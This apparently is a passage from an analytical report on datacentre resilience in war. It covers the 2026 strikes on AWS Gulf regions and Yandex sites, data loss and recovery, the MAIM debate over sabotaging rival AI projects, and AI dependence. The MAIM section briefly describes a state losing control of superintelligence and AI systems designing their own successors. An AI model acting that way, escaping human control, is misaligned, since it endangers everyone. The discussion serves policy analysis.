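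Backups can also be too close to the original data. Rough cites a 2021 fire at a French datacentre run by OVHcloud, which knocked out about 3.6 million websites. Some customers who had paid for backups then learned that OVHcloud had kept the copies at the same site.

Engineers can find such links before an emergency by switching off a service on purpose and watching what else fails. This is hard to do for a whole country because each company knows only its own suppliers and rarely its suppliers' suppliers. The bombing planners of 1943 had similar trouble tracing the links between German factories, but here even the owners may not know what their systems depend on.

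### Moving a state's records abroad

Estonia prepared for losing all its territory. It publishes its laws only digitally, and its land and population registers are also digital, so an invader who destroyed the servers could leave it unable to prove who owned what. In June 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of ten important registers in a datacentre there. Treaties protect embassies, but it wasn't clear that they would protect a room of servers with no diplomats in it. The agreement therefore gives the "data embassy" immunity similar to an embassy's, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

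Ukraine had no such arrangement when Russian troops gathered on its borders, and its law kept government data out of the public cloud. On 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, parliament passed a law that would let state bodies use cloud services. In March, the central bank let banks use cloud servers in the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada, and the cabinet allowed ministries to keep state registers abroad while martial law lasted.

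Ukraine began moving its data to the cloud before the paperwork was complete. On the day of the invasion, its ambassador in London met Liam Maxwell of Amazon Web Services, and they wrote a list by hand of the records the state most needed to protect, such as the population, land and tax registers. Amazon flew suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland, and others took them across the border. Ukrainian officials filled them with data and sent them back out of the country to be loaded into the cloud.

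Using suitcases made sense because of the amount of data. By the summer Amazon held about 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) from Ukrainian ministries, universities and companies. Over a single connection of one gigabit per second, that would have taken about two and a half years:

10 petabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 80 million seconds

Transferring the contents of an 80-terabyte device over the same line would take a week, but a car can carry several such devices to Poland in a day.

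PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved its working systems as well as copies of its data. According to Amazon, it transferred 270 applications and 4 petabytes from 3,500 servers in under 45 days. Microsoft moved many other government systems and reported that the main effort took about ten weeks. Most of these details come from the two companies, which provided their services free and had good reason to advertise the result, but independent researchers also describe an emergency transfer. The Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) concludes that Ukraine's most critical state data is now relatively safe from strikes. The Lab considers Russia more exposed because Russian law requires companies to keep citizens' personal data inside the country and sanctions have made foreign services hard to use.

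Ukraine's transfer succeeded partly because Russia had not cut its internet links or closed its western border. The transfer did not protect against all hacking. In December 2024 hackers shut down the Justice Ministry's registers of property, births and marriages, and the ministry needed about a month to restore them all. A state that keeps its data abroad also depends on its hosts. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images. It did not restrict cloud services, but it could have put pressure on those companies too.

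### Why a strike would differ from an accident

In the AWS and CrowdStrike failures, software stopped on undamaged machines, so engineers could repair both without ordering new servers. The Korean fire is closer to a strike because it burned equipment and destroyed the only copy of some data, but it affected one site in a country that had many others. After a large attack, thousands of customers would be looking for replacement servers in the same week, and the providers' remaining sites might not have room for them.

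In some ways accidents are a harder test than attacks. They come without warning, whereas Ukraine had months of warning before the invasion and still changed its law only a week before it. A software fault can also disable a whole region or millions of computers at once, and an attacker would need many missiles to do the same.

Unlike an accident, an enemy can choose the time and the sites, cut power and communications at the same time, and attack again. After the Daejeon datacentre fire, repair crews worked for weeks with electricity, spare parts and help from private companies, and had no reason to expect a second fire.

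## Wartime strikes on datacentres in 2026

Iran began firing at American bases and allies around the Persian Gulf as soon as the war started on 28 February 2026. On 1 March its drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the United Arab Emirates. AWS has two cloud regions on the Gulf, one in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran damaged both.

### Two zones lost in the Gulf

Drones struck two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another drone came down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. The ride-hailing app Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and several Emirati banks had outages.

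The UAE region had now lost two of its three availability zones. Capacity was one difficulty. The pensions office with nine servers would have been left with half the number it needed. On a normal day it could start more in the surviving zone, but now every other customer in the region wanted to do the same.

The other difficulty was data. Many cloud databases keep a copy in each of three zones and record a change only when at least two of the copies have it. This rule prevents two copies that have lost contact from recording different balances for the same bank account. If one zone fails, the other two still form a majority and the database keeps working. If two fail, the last copy may be undamaged, but the software cannot detect whether the others are destroyed or only disconnected, so it stops accepting changes. Amazon's main storage service has a similar limit, because AWS designs it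 to survive the loss of one zone.

Customers who could leave moved their work to AWS regions elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that six months after the strikes, AWS was still telling customers to move out and gave no date for reopening. The delay probably reflects more than the time needed to repair the buildings, because a company has little reason to rush new servers into a place that an enemy might hit again.

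### What Amazon could not recover

On 15 September AWS told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. News reports described the loss differently. The Hindustan Times placed it in Bahrain and one zone in the UAE. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, named the two countries. Kanchwala, in *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*, added that several zones remained offline.

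Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* gives the most precise account. AWS had written off data in one UAE zone, mec1-az2, and in every zone in Bahrain. It was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones, mec1-az1 and mec1-az3. The shorter reports are consistent with this if "offline" includes zones where AWS was still trying to recover data.

The loss applied only to data that a customer had kept nowhere else, so customers of the same region fared very differently:

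| Where the customer kept its data | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| only in mec1-az2 | lost |
| only in mec1-az1 or mec1-az3 | AWS still working on recovery |
| only in Bahrain, in one zone or several | lost |
| in the Gulf and in a region elsewhere | safe |

The third row is the most troubling because a customer in Bahrain who had followed the standard advice and paid to keep copies in several zones still lost everything. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports AWS's explanation that damage had spread over several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services are built to withstand. That describes the design fairly, but it also means that only customers who had put a copy outside Bahrain, or at least outside AWS's buildings there, were certain to keep their data.

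### A bank's datacentre in Tehran

In the same month, a strike in Tehran hit a datacentre linked to Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays many members of Iran's armed forces. Of all the datacentres hit in 2026, this one may have had the most direct connection to a country's ability to fight, because soldiers who go unpaid for long enough may stop reporting for duty.

The bank had a similar disruption during the war with Israel in June 2025, when a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the bank's data, and customers had trouble with cards and cash machines. Iran kept fighting in both wars, but this is weak evidence about what a longer failure would do. The fighting lasted only weeks, and a government can cover a few missed paydays with cash, paper lists and promises. There is also no reliable public account of what the bank lost in 2026 or how quickly it recovered.

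### Ukraine from September

Russia began attacking Ukrainian datacentres in September. By the end of the month it was calling the attacks a "mandatory digital detox", a phrase Meduza used in a headline.

Datagroup, one of Ukraine's big telecoms operators, kept running from backups, while Cosmonova, a Kyiv company that sells internet connections and server space, shut down. The most likely reason is that Datagroup had other places to run its systems and Cosmonova had too few. AWS customers with a copy abroad fared better than those without one for roughly the same reason. But two companies are a small sample, and Ukraine restricts what people may publish about strike damage, so outsiders can't tell how typical either was.

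The Digital Economic Security Lab, a research group led from Aalto University in Finland, explains why such strikes still do harm. Remote work brings Ukraine export income, and working from home keeps local firms running under bombardment. Soldiers use the internet to stay in touch with their families, and reportedly for some tactical communications. The state's most important records were safer because officials had copied them abroad in 2022.

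The effects are also hard to measure because Russia was attacking the power grid at the same time. If a household in Kharkiv goes offline for an evening, the cause could be a damaged server, a phone mast without power or a flat battery in the router.

### Three Yandex sites in four days

Ukraine described its strikes on Russian datacentres as a response to Russia's. Ukraine's first target was Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine as well as maps, email, taxis, food delivery, payments and a voice assistant called Alice. Yandex also rents cloud computing to more than 50,000 businesses. It had six large datacentres according to most reports, and five according to some early ones.

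Drones started a fire at the datacentre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, during the night of 7 to 8 October, and the site stopped operating. On 9 October drones disabled several modules of a second datacentre, in Kaluga. A third strike, on 11 October, completely stopped operations at a datacentre in Vladimir. Yandex said nobody was hurt in any of the strikes.

Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that people could not order taxis or food, open their email or reach their stored files. The outage also disrupted the website of St Petersburg's airport, news sites, a large fast-food chain and a service that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Some Yandex Pay customers found their money frozen. "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food," one wrote. Yandex replied that the funds were safe but could not give a date for restoring full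 service.

The outages also affected countries that no drone had hit. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or meals through Yandex's apps, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems. None of these countries had a role in the attack or in deciding where Yandex put its servers.

### Why drills for losing one site were not enough

According to a BBC report cited by Meduza, Yandex had rehearsed for a disaster by regularly shutting down one of its six datacentres and moving the work to the others.

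But a drill for one lost site shows only that the other five can carry the load. Suppose the six sites are equal, and Yandex has just enough spare capacity to run everything on five. The spare capacity then disappears with the first loss:

| Sites lost | Capacity left (sites) | Work to do (sites' worth) | Share of work that can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
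| 3 | 3 | 5 | 60% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because the real sites were not equal and part of Kaluga kept running, but they match the order of events. After the first strike, Yandex moved the work elsewhere and warned that customers might have trouble starting anything new. After the third, it declared an emergency. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, concluded that the company had "run out of spare capacity".

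Planning for the loss of one site is sensible when failures are accidental. If each of six sites had a 1% chance of being out of action in any given month, independently of the others, three or more would be out in the same month about once every 4,000 years. Few companies would pay for protection against that. But an enemy with enough drones can hit several sites deliberately, so their failures are no longer independent and the calculation doesn't apply.

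The strikes put backup copies of data at risk as well as capacity. *Когда сервисы "Яндекса" вернутся к нормальной работе* (Бевза, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, quotes Leonid Konik, who runs the telecoms publisher ComNews. As far as he knew, Yandex fully backed up each datacentre at another. That protects the data if one site burns, but if three are hit, some data may have been stored at one damaged site and backed up only at another.

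Two of Yandex's cloud zones went down together, one after the strike on Sasovo and the other after the strike on Vladimir. Yandex called what remained of the platform "unstable" and told customers to use any other recovery plan they had, according to ServerNews' *«Яндекс» предупредила о полной остановке работы ЦОД во Владимире* (2026). The Gulf strikes had caused the same failure seven months earlier. Yandex had apparently not redesigned its cloud since then, but seven months is a short time to move a large company's computing, and Russian law and sanctions left it few places abroad to move to.

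On the day of the third strike, Yandex also changed its user agreement to class drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control and to refuse liability for their consequences. Meduza takes the change as evidence that the company had not expected drones when it designed its datacentres.

### How Yandex brought its services back

Recovery was much faster than one would expect from the damage. By the evening of 11 October, the day of the third strike, Yandex said people could again access search, maps, taxis, email and Alice, though some functions were missing and new faults appeared the next day.

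| Date | What Yandex reported |
|---|---|
| 11 October, evening | access restored to most popular services |
| 12 October | cloud platform running in a limited mode |
| 28 October | 96% of data on Yandex Disk accessible |
| 29 October | key functions of all services restored |
| 10 November | 97.16% of cloud customers' data accessible, the rest lost |
| 19 November | 99.55% of Disk data accessible |
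| 2 December | 99.99% of Disk files accessible |

Yandex Disk is a service for storing personal files and photographs. The October figure for it comes from Коммерсантъ's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026), and the date for all services comes from Ведомости's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). In December Yandex published its own account of the recovery, which Ведомости's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) covers.

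Yandex itself decided which functions counted as key. Three weeks after Yandex declared all key functions restored, Коммерсантъ's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026) reported that all of Disk's main functions were working again, including automatic photo uploads, video playback and downloading whole folders. At least some of these were probably still missing at the end of October. Even so, independent reporters and millions of users would have noticed if taxis, payments or email had not come back.

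Yandex restored its core services so quickly by using other computers, since nobody could have rebuilt the damaged sites in three weeks. Some specialists had predicted that these services might stabilise in two or three weeks if Yandex redirected traffic and switched off less important functions, and it took about that long. Russia's minister for digital development, Maksut Shadaev, said Yandex had moved its key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance, and that his ministry had helped to find more. Yandex also arranged for three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to take on its cloud customers quickly.

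Russian officials and industry figures presented all this as proof of good planning. In *Эксперт рассказал, благодаря чему "Яндекс" смог оперативно восстановить данные* (Теляшев, 2026), a Russian state media report, the head of a trade association for online platforms attributed Yandex's quick recovery to keeping data on servers in several places. He was right about the consumer services, which could not have come back within hours otherwise, but his explanation was not true for many cloud customers.

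On 12 October the cloud's control panel worked, but only part of the computing power was available. Databases had faults, storage was slow, and the monitoring service, which shows customers whether their systems are healthy, was down. Yandex had stopped giving out extra capacity, so only customers who already had servers running in a surviving zone, or at another company, had the capacity they needed.

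Moving a business to another cloud takes work. Yandex had designed its own servers, and Konik doubted that its applications would run in someone else's datacentre without changes. He also doubted that the market had enough free space. The Digital Economic Security Lab cites the national grid operator's figure of 4.2 GW for the total capacity of Russian datacentres, but notes that much of this is for mining cryptocurrency. Mining machines do only one kind of calculation and can't run a bank's accounts, so most of the apparent spare capacity was unusable.

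The damaged equipment will take far longer to replace. Experts consulted by Kommersant estimated about six months, and the Lab adds that some capacity reportedly won't be restored. Until Yandex has rebuilt, it would have less spare capacity to cope with another strike than it had on 8 October.

### The data that cloud customers lost

On 10 November Yandex announced that it could not restore 2.84% of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the company attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and to customers having no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools kept all their data.

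Yandex did not say how much data this was, how many customers lost data or how it calculated the percentage (EconoTimes, *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable*, 2026). Meduza used the company's report for 2025 to estimate the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes and tens of millions of files. That would be more than a hundred times what South Korean officials lost in the Daejeon fire, and ten times what Amazon had stored for Ukraine by the summer of 2022.

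The estimate is rough. If both of Meduza's figures are right, the average lost file was at least a gigabyte, about the size of a film. Files that big are often disk images, video or old archives, and some of them may matter little to their owners. Volume is also a poor measure of harm, because a small firm's accounts might fit on a memory stick and losing them could close the firm.

Yandex Disk also had equipment in the damaged datacentres, yet Yandex recovered all but 0.01% of Disk files. Disk probably fared better because Yandex ran it and was responsible for copying the files, which it would have spread over several sites. A cloud customer who rents a virtual machine (a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer) normally gets a disk in one zone and has to arrange any copy elsewhere. The data that AWS wrote off in mec1-az2 was also stored in only one zone.

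With its phrase about customers without backups, Yandex puts the blame on them. They could have had backups, but until the strikes they had to switch them on themselves, and people tend to keep default settings. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that Yandex has since made backups the default for new virtual machines, though customers can still refuse them. The company is also spreading its cloud over more separate sites in the Russian regions. Making backups the default costs Yandex very little and would have saved much of what its customers lost.

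### Yandex's supercomputers

Two of the datacentres that stopped also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. For two weeks nobody outside the company knew whether the machines had survived, and some reports suggested that the strikes had derailed Russian AI research.

Yandex then told the Russian edition of Forbes that none of the three supercomputers was harmed. It had removed them from the damaged buildings and was installing them elsewhere, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников* (2026). The claim is convenient for Yandex, and outsiders have not inspected the machines. *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) still appeared in mid-November under a headline that called them damaged. That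 headline is weak evidence against a specific statement from the owner, and a fire can stop a datacentre without reaching every room. Two weeks later Yandex also admitted that it had lost customers' data, which was probably more embarrassing than admitting that a supercomputer was broken. Its statement is probably true, or nearly so.

The two supercomputers moved by lorry from Sasovo were undamaged, but they were out of use from 8 October until at least 27 October, when Yandex was still setting them up. Any training run on them had to stop for about three weeks or more. If the engineers had saved the state of the calculation, as they routinely do, they could resume the run from that point, and the delay would be modest for a project that takes months.

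The three machines are also small and old by current standards. Yandex brought them into service in 2020 and 2021 with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them, and in June 2026 they ranked 101st, 134th and 161st on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers. A leading training run in the United States can use more than 100,000 newer chips. Yandex presumably owns other AI hardware, but if these machines were what was mainly at risk, its losses from the strikes could hardly have derailed a national research programme.

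Running finished models was the more visible problem. Sberbank's AI assistant had an outage, and Yandex's AI platform for businesses was only partly working on 12 October. Yandex's assistant, Alice, was back on the evening of the third strike, presumably because the company could run it on other machines.

### Sberbank and VK

After attacking Yandex, Ukraine struck other companies' datacentres. By 16 October drones had attacked one in Balakovo used by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. All its systems were working normally afterwards, according to a ServerNews headline. Later that month a drone attack hit a datacentre in the Leningrad region belonging to VK, which runs the social network VKontakte. *Восстановление после атак* (Ветохин, 2026), an article on the Russian news site FedPress, describes mass attacks on Russian datacentres in both October and November.

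Sberbank is a useful comparison with Yandex. A large bank can lose its licence if it loses its records, so it has strong reasons to keep full copies ready at other sites. Sberbank also suffered only one strike on one site, which Yandex had planned for and would probably have handled too, so the bank's response doesn't show that it could have coped with three.

VK's cloud was also one of the three to which Yandex was sending stranded customers. Nobody has said whether the site that drones attacked was taking in these customers, but a business that moved from Yandex to VK was still relying on a company within reach of the same drones.

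### Government

The Associated Press reported in October that commercial courts had postponed hearings. A national volunteering website was showing an error page in the middle of that month. Few other Russian government services are known to have failed.

The Digital Economic Security Lab concludes that the reason is that most of the Russian state's important systems run outside Yandex, in government datacentres, with state-linked companies, or abroad, though it doesn't know in what proportions. The lab examined public records that show which companies handle email and deliver web pages for an internet domain, such as a ministry's. Only about 5% of the Russian public-sector domains in its sample appeared to depend directly on Yandex.

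The 5% figure is a minimum. It leaves out any ministry that ran a database on Yandex's cloud but handled its own email, or that bought the service through another company. It also counts a village council and a tax office equally. A few serious dependencies could therefore have been missed, but widespread dependence is unlikely, because many more government websites would then have visibly gone down in October.

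In the same records, about 11% of public-sector domains in Tajikistan and 7% in Kazakhstan appeared to use Yandex for email in 2025, in both cases a larger share than in Russia. Yandex's email comes with file storage and calendars, so a Tajik department could lose all three at once because of a war in which its country is neutral.

### National output and the armed forces

The strikes cost Yandex money. As AWS had done in the Gulf, it gave cloud customers free service, which lasted until the end of October, and on 29 October it withdrew its annual revenue forecast. The 12% rise in quarterly revenue announced the same day does not show resilience, because the quarter ended on 30 September, before the first drone strike.

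A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Yandex's revenue in 2025 was about 1.4 trillion roubles, and Russia's national output was a little over 200 trillion. If the company had lost half its revenue for two full weeks, the loss would have been

1.4 trillion × (2 ÷ 52) × 0.5 ≈ 27 billion roubles

or about 0.013% of a year's national output. Most services came back sooner than that, so the true loss was probably smaller.

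The shops, restaurants, websites and drivers that use Yandex's systems lost more than the company did, but no one has published a sound estimate of how much. Their losses could be many times Yandex's own and still be too small to see in national statistics. In November they would also have been hard to separate from the effects of the fuel shortage, which was doing far more damage to the economy by then and left delivery drivers without petrol unable to earn even when the app worked.

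There is no public evidence that the strikes weakened Russia's forces at the front. Just over three weeks after the strike on Vladimir, Russia carried out its heaviest attack of the year so far on Ukraine's energy system. The Vladimir strike was unlikely to affect that attack, because Russia had already built the weapons it used and its military networks are separate from Yandex's. Any delays in designing, ordering or transporting weapons could take months to appear and might never become public.

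The strikes apparently disrupted Russia's propaganda. Cybersecurity experts quoted by Meduza said that traffic from Russian social media bots fell to 49% of its usual level, and President Zelensky said there was less hatred and provocation online as a result. He had good reason to welcome this finding, and the figure covers only the first few days. If the figure is right, the drop in bot traffic is the clearest known effect of the strikes on anything the Russian state might use as a weapon, but it would have been easy to reverse once servers were available again.

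### Whether such strikes are effective

In October 2026, while much of Yandex was still disrupted, the historian Phillips O'Brien argued that strikes on datacentres are effective. He had considerable evidence from that month, when a small number of drones interrupted ordinary life across Russia and in several neighbouring countries and destroyed equipment that would take half a year to replace.

Events over the following weeks weakened the case. By the end of October Yandex's main services were running again, the state had kept working, and the army had kept fighting. O'Brien's own standard for the Second World War counts weapons that never reach the front, and so far no such losses have been identified.

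Russia's quick recovery doesn't prove that datacentres are poor targets. By 10 November drones had attacked Yandex's datacentres only three times, all within four days, and the company could then spend weeks moving work onto its remaining sites without losing another. German fuel plants also restarted within days of the first raids in 1944, but they failed because the bombers kept coming back. Yandex had no spare capacity left on 11 October. If Ukraine had struck again that week, at Yandex or at the competitors taking its customers, the outages might have lasted much longer and spread further.

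O'Brien may also be right that attacks do harm that does not show up as lost output. Russia's digital and defence ministries are discussing how to protect datacentres, and operators are reportedly buying anti-drone equipment. Air defences used to guard datacentres are unavailable to guard refineries, which Russia was losing in November. The Blitz tied up British people and equipment in much the same way.

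The strikes seem to have succeeded in causing losses and disruption, but not, by early December, in reducing Russia's ability to govern or fight. Later evidence, particularly on weapons production, could still support O'Brien's argument. The evidence so far gives little support to the older hope that a state will stop working once an enemy hits the right few buildings.

The Gulf, Ukrainian and Russian cases compare as follows:

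| | UAE and Bahrain | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | March | from September | from 8 October |
| Damage | two of three UAE zones at first, several zones in Bahrain by September | datacentres of companies including Datagroup and Cosmonova | two Yandex sites stopped and one partly disabled; attacks on Sberbank and VK sites |
| Services lost | banking, payment and ride-hailing apps | Cosmonova shut down, Datagroup kept running | taxis, payments, email, stored files, many companies' websites |
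| How services returned | customers moved to other regions | Datagroup used backups | reserve sites, competitors' clouds, less important functions switched off |
| Time to recover | no reopening date after six months | not published | hours to three weeks for main services, about six months for equipment |
| Permanent data loss | data kept only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain | not published | 2.84% of Yandex Cloud customers' data |
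| Known effect on government | none reported | small, with key records already abroad | some court delays, few websites down |
| Known effect on fighting | none reported | none that can be separated from the blackouts | none at the front, possibly fewer bots for a time |

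## What a larger strike would do to a state that relies on AI

The debate about attacking AI datacentres began before the strikes of 2026. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicted that states would threaten to sabotage any rival that came close to dominating AI, and it did much to make strategists see AI datacentres as targets. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and when the paper came out Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training models.

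### The case for threatening a rival's AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If only one state had it, that state might design weapons nobody could counter, and perhaps defences that would make its rivals' nuclear missiles useless. It might also lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded.

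The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It describes a ladder of possible attacks. A state might begin with spying and hidden sabotage of training runs, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb datacentres only if those failed. The next step up would be to attack targets unrelated to AI. Ideally the conflict doesn't escalate far, because each side expects a bid for dominance to fail and slows down or negotiates instead.

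In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers. They argue that states could disrupt such a project because its datacentres would be too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain.

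### What the critics say

Many critics doubt that sabotage would stop a project for long. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model if someone corrupts its training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay also cites war games in which American and Chinese players repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI admits the sample is small.

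Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a developer could move its training to another site or rebuild. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, but it also predicts that threats would slow AI only temporarily.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even against a rival who ignores it. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and by refusing to negotiate it would show everyone else what it intended. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that no state would dare to try.

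Another difficulty is deciding when to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that governments would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the proposal admits. They may also have little time to act. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks AI that improves itself could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years.

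They also argue that a vague threat can work. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how bad, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But this is weak evidence, because few states have had any reason to black out the United States in peacetime.

The target state might not believe a threat of such a strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer some cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

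Mazarr, of RAND, also fears that two governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They are right that suspicion and poor intelligence would exist anyway, but a declared policy of attacking first gives a rival one more reason to hide its work or strike early.

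Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side wins. He recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, then spread out and protect their own and keep the means to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure resilient, whoever is ahead.

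### Stopping a project and disabling a country

The debate about MAIM mostly concerns stopping an AI project, which is a different task from disabling a country. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, with 40 in a few huge training sites and 60 in many smaller sites that serve customers. An enemy that destroyed the training sites might stop the next model, but shops, banks and ministries would carry on. To disable the country, the enemy would have to destroy so much of the other 60 that too little remained even for hospitals, waterworks and the army.

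The two tasks also differ in how long the damage must last. If the country's compute doubles every year, an attack that destroys 90 of its 100 units leaves 10, and the next year's deliveries add 100. The country ends the year with 110 units instead of 200, about a year behind. That assumes the chip factories survive and the country has buildings and power for the new machines. A year's delay might decide an AI race. But people can't wait a year for clean water, so the country would have to restore its most important services long before the new chips arrived.

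Hendrycks and his co-authors want attackers to spare ordinary AI services, and they hope inspections would show which projects were dangerous. But one building often hosts both kinds of work, and most chips that train a model can also run it. An attack on a project could therefore accidentally cut off a hospital's AI services. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) expects some attackers to damage an economy deliberately, either as a whole or in industries such as materials and biochemistry where AI speeds up research.

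### How far work depends on AI

After the Gulf strikes, Jabbour (2026), of the World Economic Forum, wrote that there was already "profound industrial dependence on AI inference". The Modern War Institute article is more careful, and only discusses what defence planners should do if much of an economy came to depend on a few dozen giant campuses.

High usage of AI is weak evidence of dependence on it. OpenAI researchers and the economist David Deming found that about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT each week in July 2025, but more than 70% of their messages were unrelated to work.

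Employment data from the same year suggest a modest effect, with a worrying exception among young workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in jobs such as accounting, teaching and software development. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time and had no measurable effect on pay or hours. But Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of experienced workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly. If AI caused this, firms were hiring fewer beginners to learn the work while keeping their experienced staff.

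AI laboratories depend on AI far more than most employers. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used its model, Claude, in about 60% of their work and got roughly 50% more done. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Yet more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. These figures are the employees' own estimates, and Anthropic sells Claude.

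Reliance has grown since these studies, because models can now do much longer tasks and companies have kept building datacentres to run them. If AI suddenly became unavailable in late 2026, software firms and AI laboratories would probably lose a large part of their output at once. Most other employers probably still have people who could do the work, though more slowly. Losing ordinary cloud services would hurt them much more, since a shop can write its own advertisements but can't easily take payments without a network.

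### Work that people could take back

Whether people can resume a task depends on what their employer did after handing it to AI. Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who each settle 20 claims a day. It brings in AI and keeps 30 people to check the results. If the AI then stops, those 30 can settle 600 claims a day by hand, down from 2,000. In the first few months the insurer could call back some of the 70 who left. After five years most of them will have other jobs, the paper forms will be out of date, and some of the 30 checkers will never have settled a claim themselves.

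Skills can fade even while people keep their jobs. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics followed experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced AI. The study was not a controlled experiment, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If AI did cause the drop, the effect appeared within months.

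People who still know how to work manually can keep much of a company running without its computers. In March 2019 hackers locked computers around the world belonging to Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Staff switched production lines to manual control and worked from paper, and at some plants retired workers came back to help. A week later the company's worst-hit division was running at 70 to 80% of normal output, apart from one unit that had almost stopped. The rest of the economy was working normally, so Norsk Hydro could still buy power, use its banks and bring in outside experts.

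Some work is impossible to do manually. Nobody can check every card payment for fraud by hand, and a company may own millions of lines of AI-written code that none of its programmers has read. Customers would have to accept a cruder service, such as a low limit on every payment, until the computers were working again.

### A rough estimate of lost output

The formula that gave the losses for fuel and gas also works for compute. Suppose a country spends 2% of its total costs on compute, and an attack leaves it with a tenth of what it had. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the formula gives

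Y = 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 × 10) ≈ 0.85

so output falls by about 15%. If σ is 0.2, it gives

Y = (0.98 + 0.02 × 10,000)^(−1/4) ≈ 0.27

and output falls by about 73%. The table adds a smaller loss of compute and two other cost shares.

| Cost share of compute | σ | Output lost if half the compute goes | Output lost if nine-tenths goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 2% | 63% |
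| 2% | 0.5 | 2% | 15% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 6% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5% | 31% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 13% | 79% |

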